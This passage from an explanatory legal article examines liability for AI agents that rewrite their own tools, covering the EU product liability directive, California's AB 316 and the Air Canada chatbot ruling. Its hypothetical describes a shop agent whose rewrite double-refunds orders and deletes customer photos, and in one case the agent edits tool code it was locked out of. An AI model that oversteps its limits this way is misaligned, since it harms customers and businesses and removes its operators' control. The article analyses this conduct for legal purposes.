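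The rules of evidence favour companies that keep good records. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut these presumptions, but that would be hard for a developer that can't reconstruct how its agent changed.

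### California's limit on blaming the AI

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The principle is old in finance. An article in the National Law Review notes that a firm can't avoid liability for a faulty trading algorithm by blaming the software.

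The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a case in which Air Canada tried a similar argument. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but Air Canada, like the shop, was a company answering for an agent that dealt with its customers.

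AB 316 removes one defence, but the injured person still has to prove every element of the claim. In a negligence case, this means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells navigation software without testing it around road closures. If a car using the software hits a pedestrian, the company can't blame the software's autonomy, but it can argue that the car's manufacturer should have included a manual override.

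The technology industry group TechNet objected that the bill would in effect impose strict liability, or liability without fault. The final text answers much of this objection by explicitly preserving the other defences, but the line between banned and permitted arguments remains difficult to draw. A defendant may not argue that the agent acted by itself but may argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen the agent's action, even though the facts behind both arguments may be identical. The Assembly's analysis describes the bill as an attempt to block arguments that an AI acted unforeseeably, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that allows evidence about foreseeability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) had warned that courts may struggle to apply foreseeability to autonomous systems at all. As of September 2025, no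 court had tested the autonomy defence, according to the Assembly.

### One rewritten tool

Suppose the developer starts selling the agent in 2027, and the shop's copy rewrites the tool that closes cancelled orders. The new version refunds some orders twice, which costs the shop $12,000. It also deletes photographs that 40 customers had uploaded for printing on mugs, and each customer pays $100 to recover them. These figures are illustrative.

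The shop can't recover its $12,000 under the EU directive, because it is a company and has lost only money. Its claim depends mainly on its contract with the developer, which may cap the developer's liability. The customers can claim their $4,000 under the directive, because they are private individuals who lost personal data. If the shop had restored the photographs from a backup free of charge, the customers would have no material loss to claim.

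The table shows how the legal position changes with the history of the rewrite. Its last column assumes that the agent is a high-risk system and that the AI Act's postponed rules apply.

| What happened | Customers' claim in the EU | Customers' negligence claim in California | Provider under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer allowed such changes in advance | Against the developer | Strong against a developer that tested them poorly | The developer, with no new assessment if it had assessed the change in advance |
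| The shop enabled them | Possibly against the shop, the developer or both | Strong against a shop that ignored a known risk | The shop, if the modification is substantial |
| Neither foresaw them | Against the developer | Weak, unless they should have been foreseeable | Unclear, but probably the developer |

If the developer's documentation allows the agent to rewrite order tools, the rewrite is within the developer's control. Planning the rewrite in advance may spare the developer a new conformity assessment, but it doesn't excuse a defective result. Even if the shop should have noticed the defect, the developer owes the customers just as much, because the directive does not allow a reduction for the acts of third parties. In California, by contrast, the developer can present evidence of the shop's share of the fault.

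The second case is the hardest to resolve under EU law. Suppose the developer delivers the agent with its tool code locked, and the shop unlocks it against the developer's instructions. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service legally counts as its manufacturer, so the customers could claim from the shop. But if the developer can still send updates, recital 19 suggests that the agent never left the developer's control. The developer might then be liable for a change it had prohibited. Under recital 18, leaving something technically possible does not amount to consent, which supports the developer, but that recital is about adding components to a product rather than unlocking its code. The directive's definition of control lists consent and the ability to update without making clear whether either is enough, so a court will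 have to decide.

The shop also risks being held liable as the manufacturer if it gave the agent its own brand name, as many companies do with their chatbots. A company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name on it is liable as one. Whether a shop's name at the top of a chat window has this effect is also untested.

Suppose instead that both companies believed the tool code was locked, and the agent found a way to edit it. In the EU, this hardly weakens the customers' claim, because the directive does not require fault and recital 32 describes products that develop unexpected behaviour. In California, these facts help the defence most. Neither company can blame the agent, but both can argue that a careful company would not have foreseen the rewrite. The customers would have to show that it would have, for example with published cases of agents editing files they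 had been instructed to leave alone, or with the developer's own test results.

The shop and the developer can specify in their contract which tools the agent may edit, who may unlock the others, who keeps the change record and who bears the cost of a harmful change. But the contract can't limit what either company owes the customers under the EU directive. If both are liable, the directive lets the customers claim the full amount from either, and the company that pays can then seek a share from the other.
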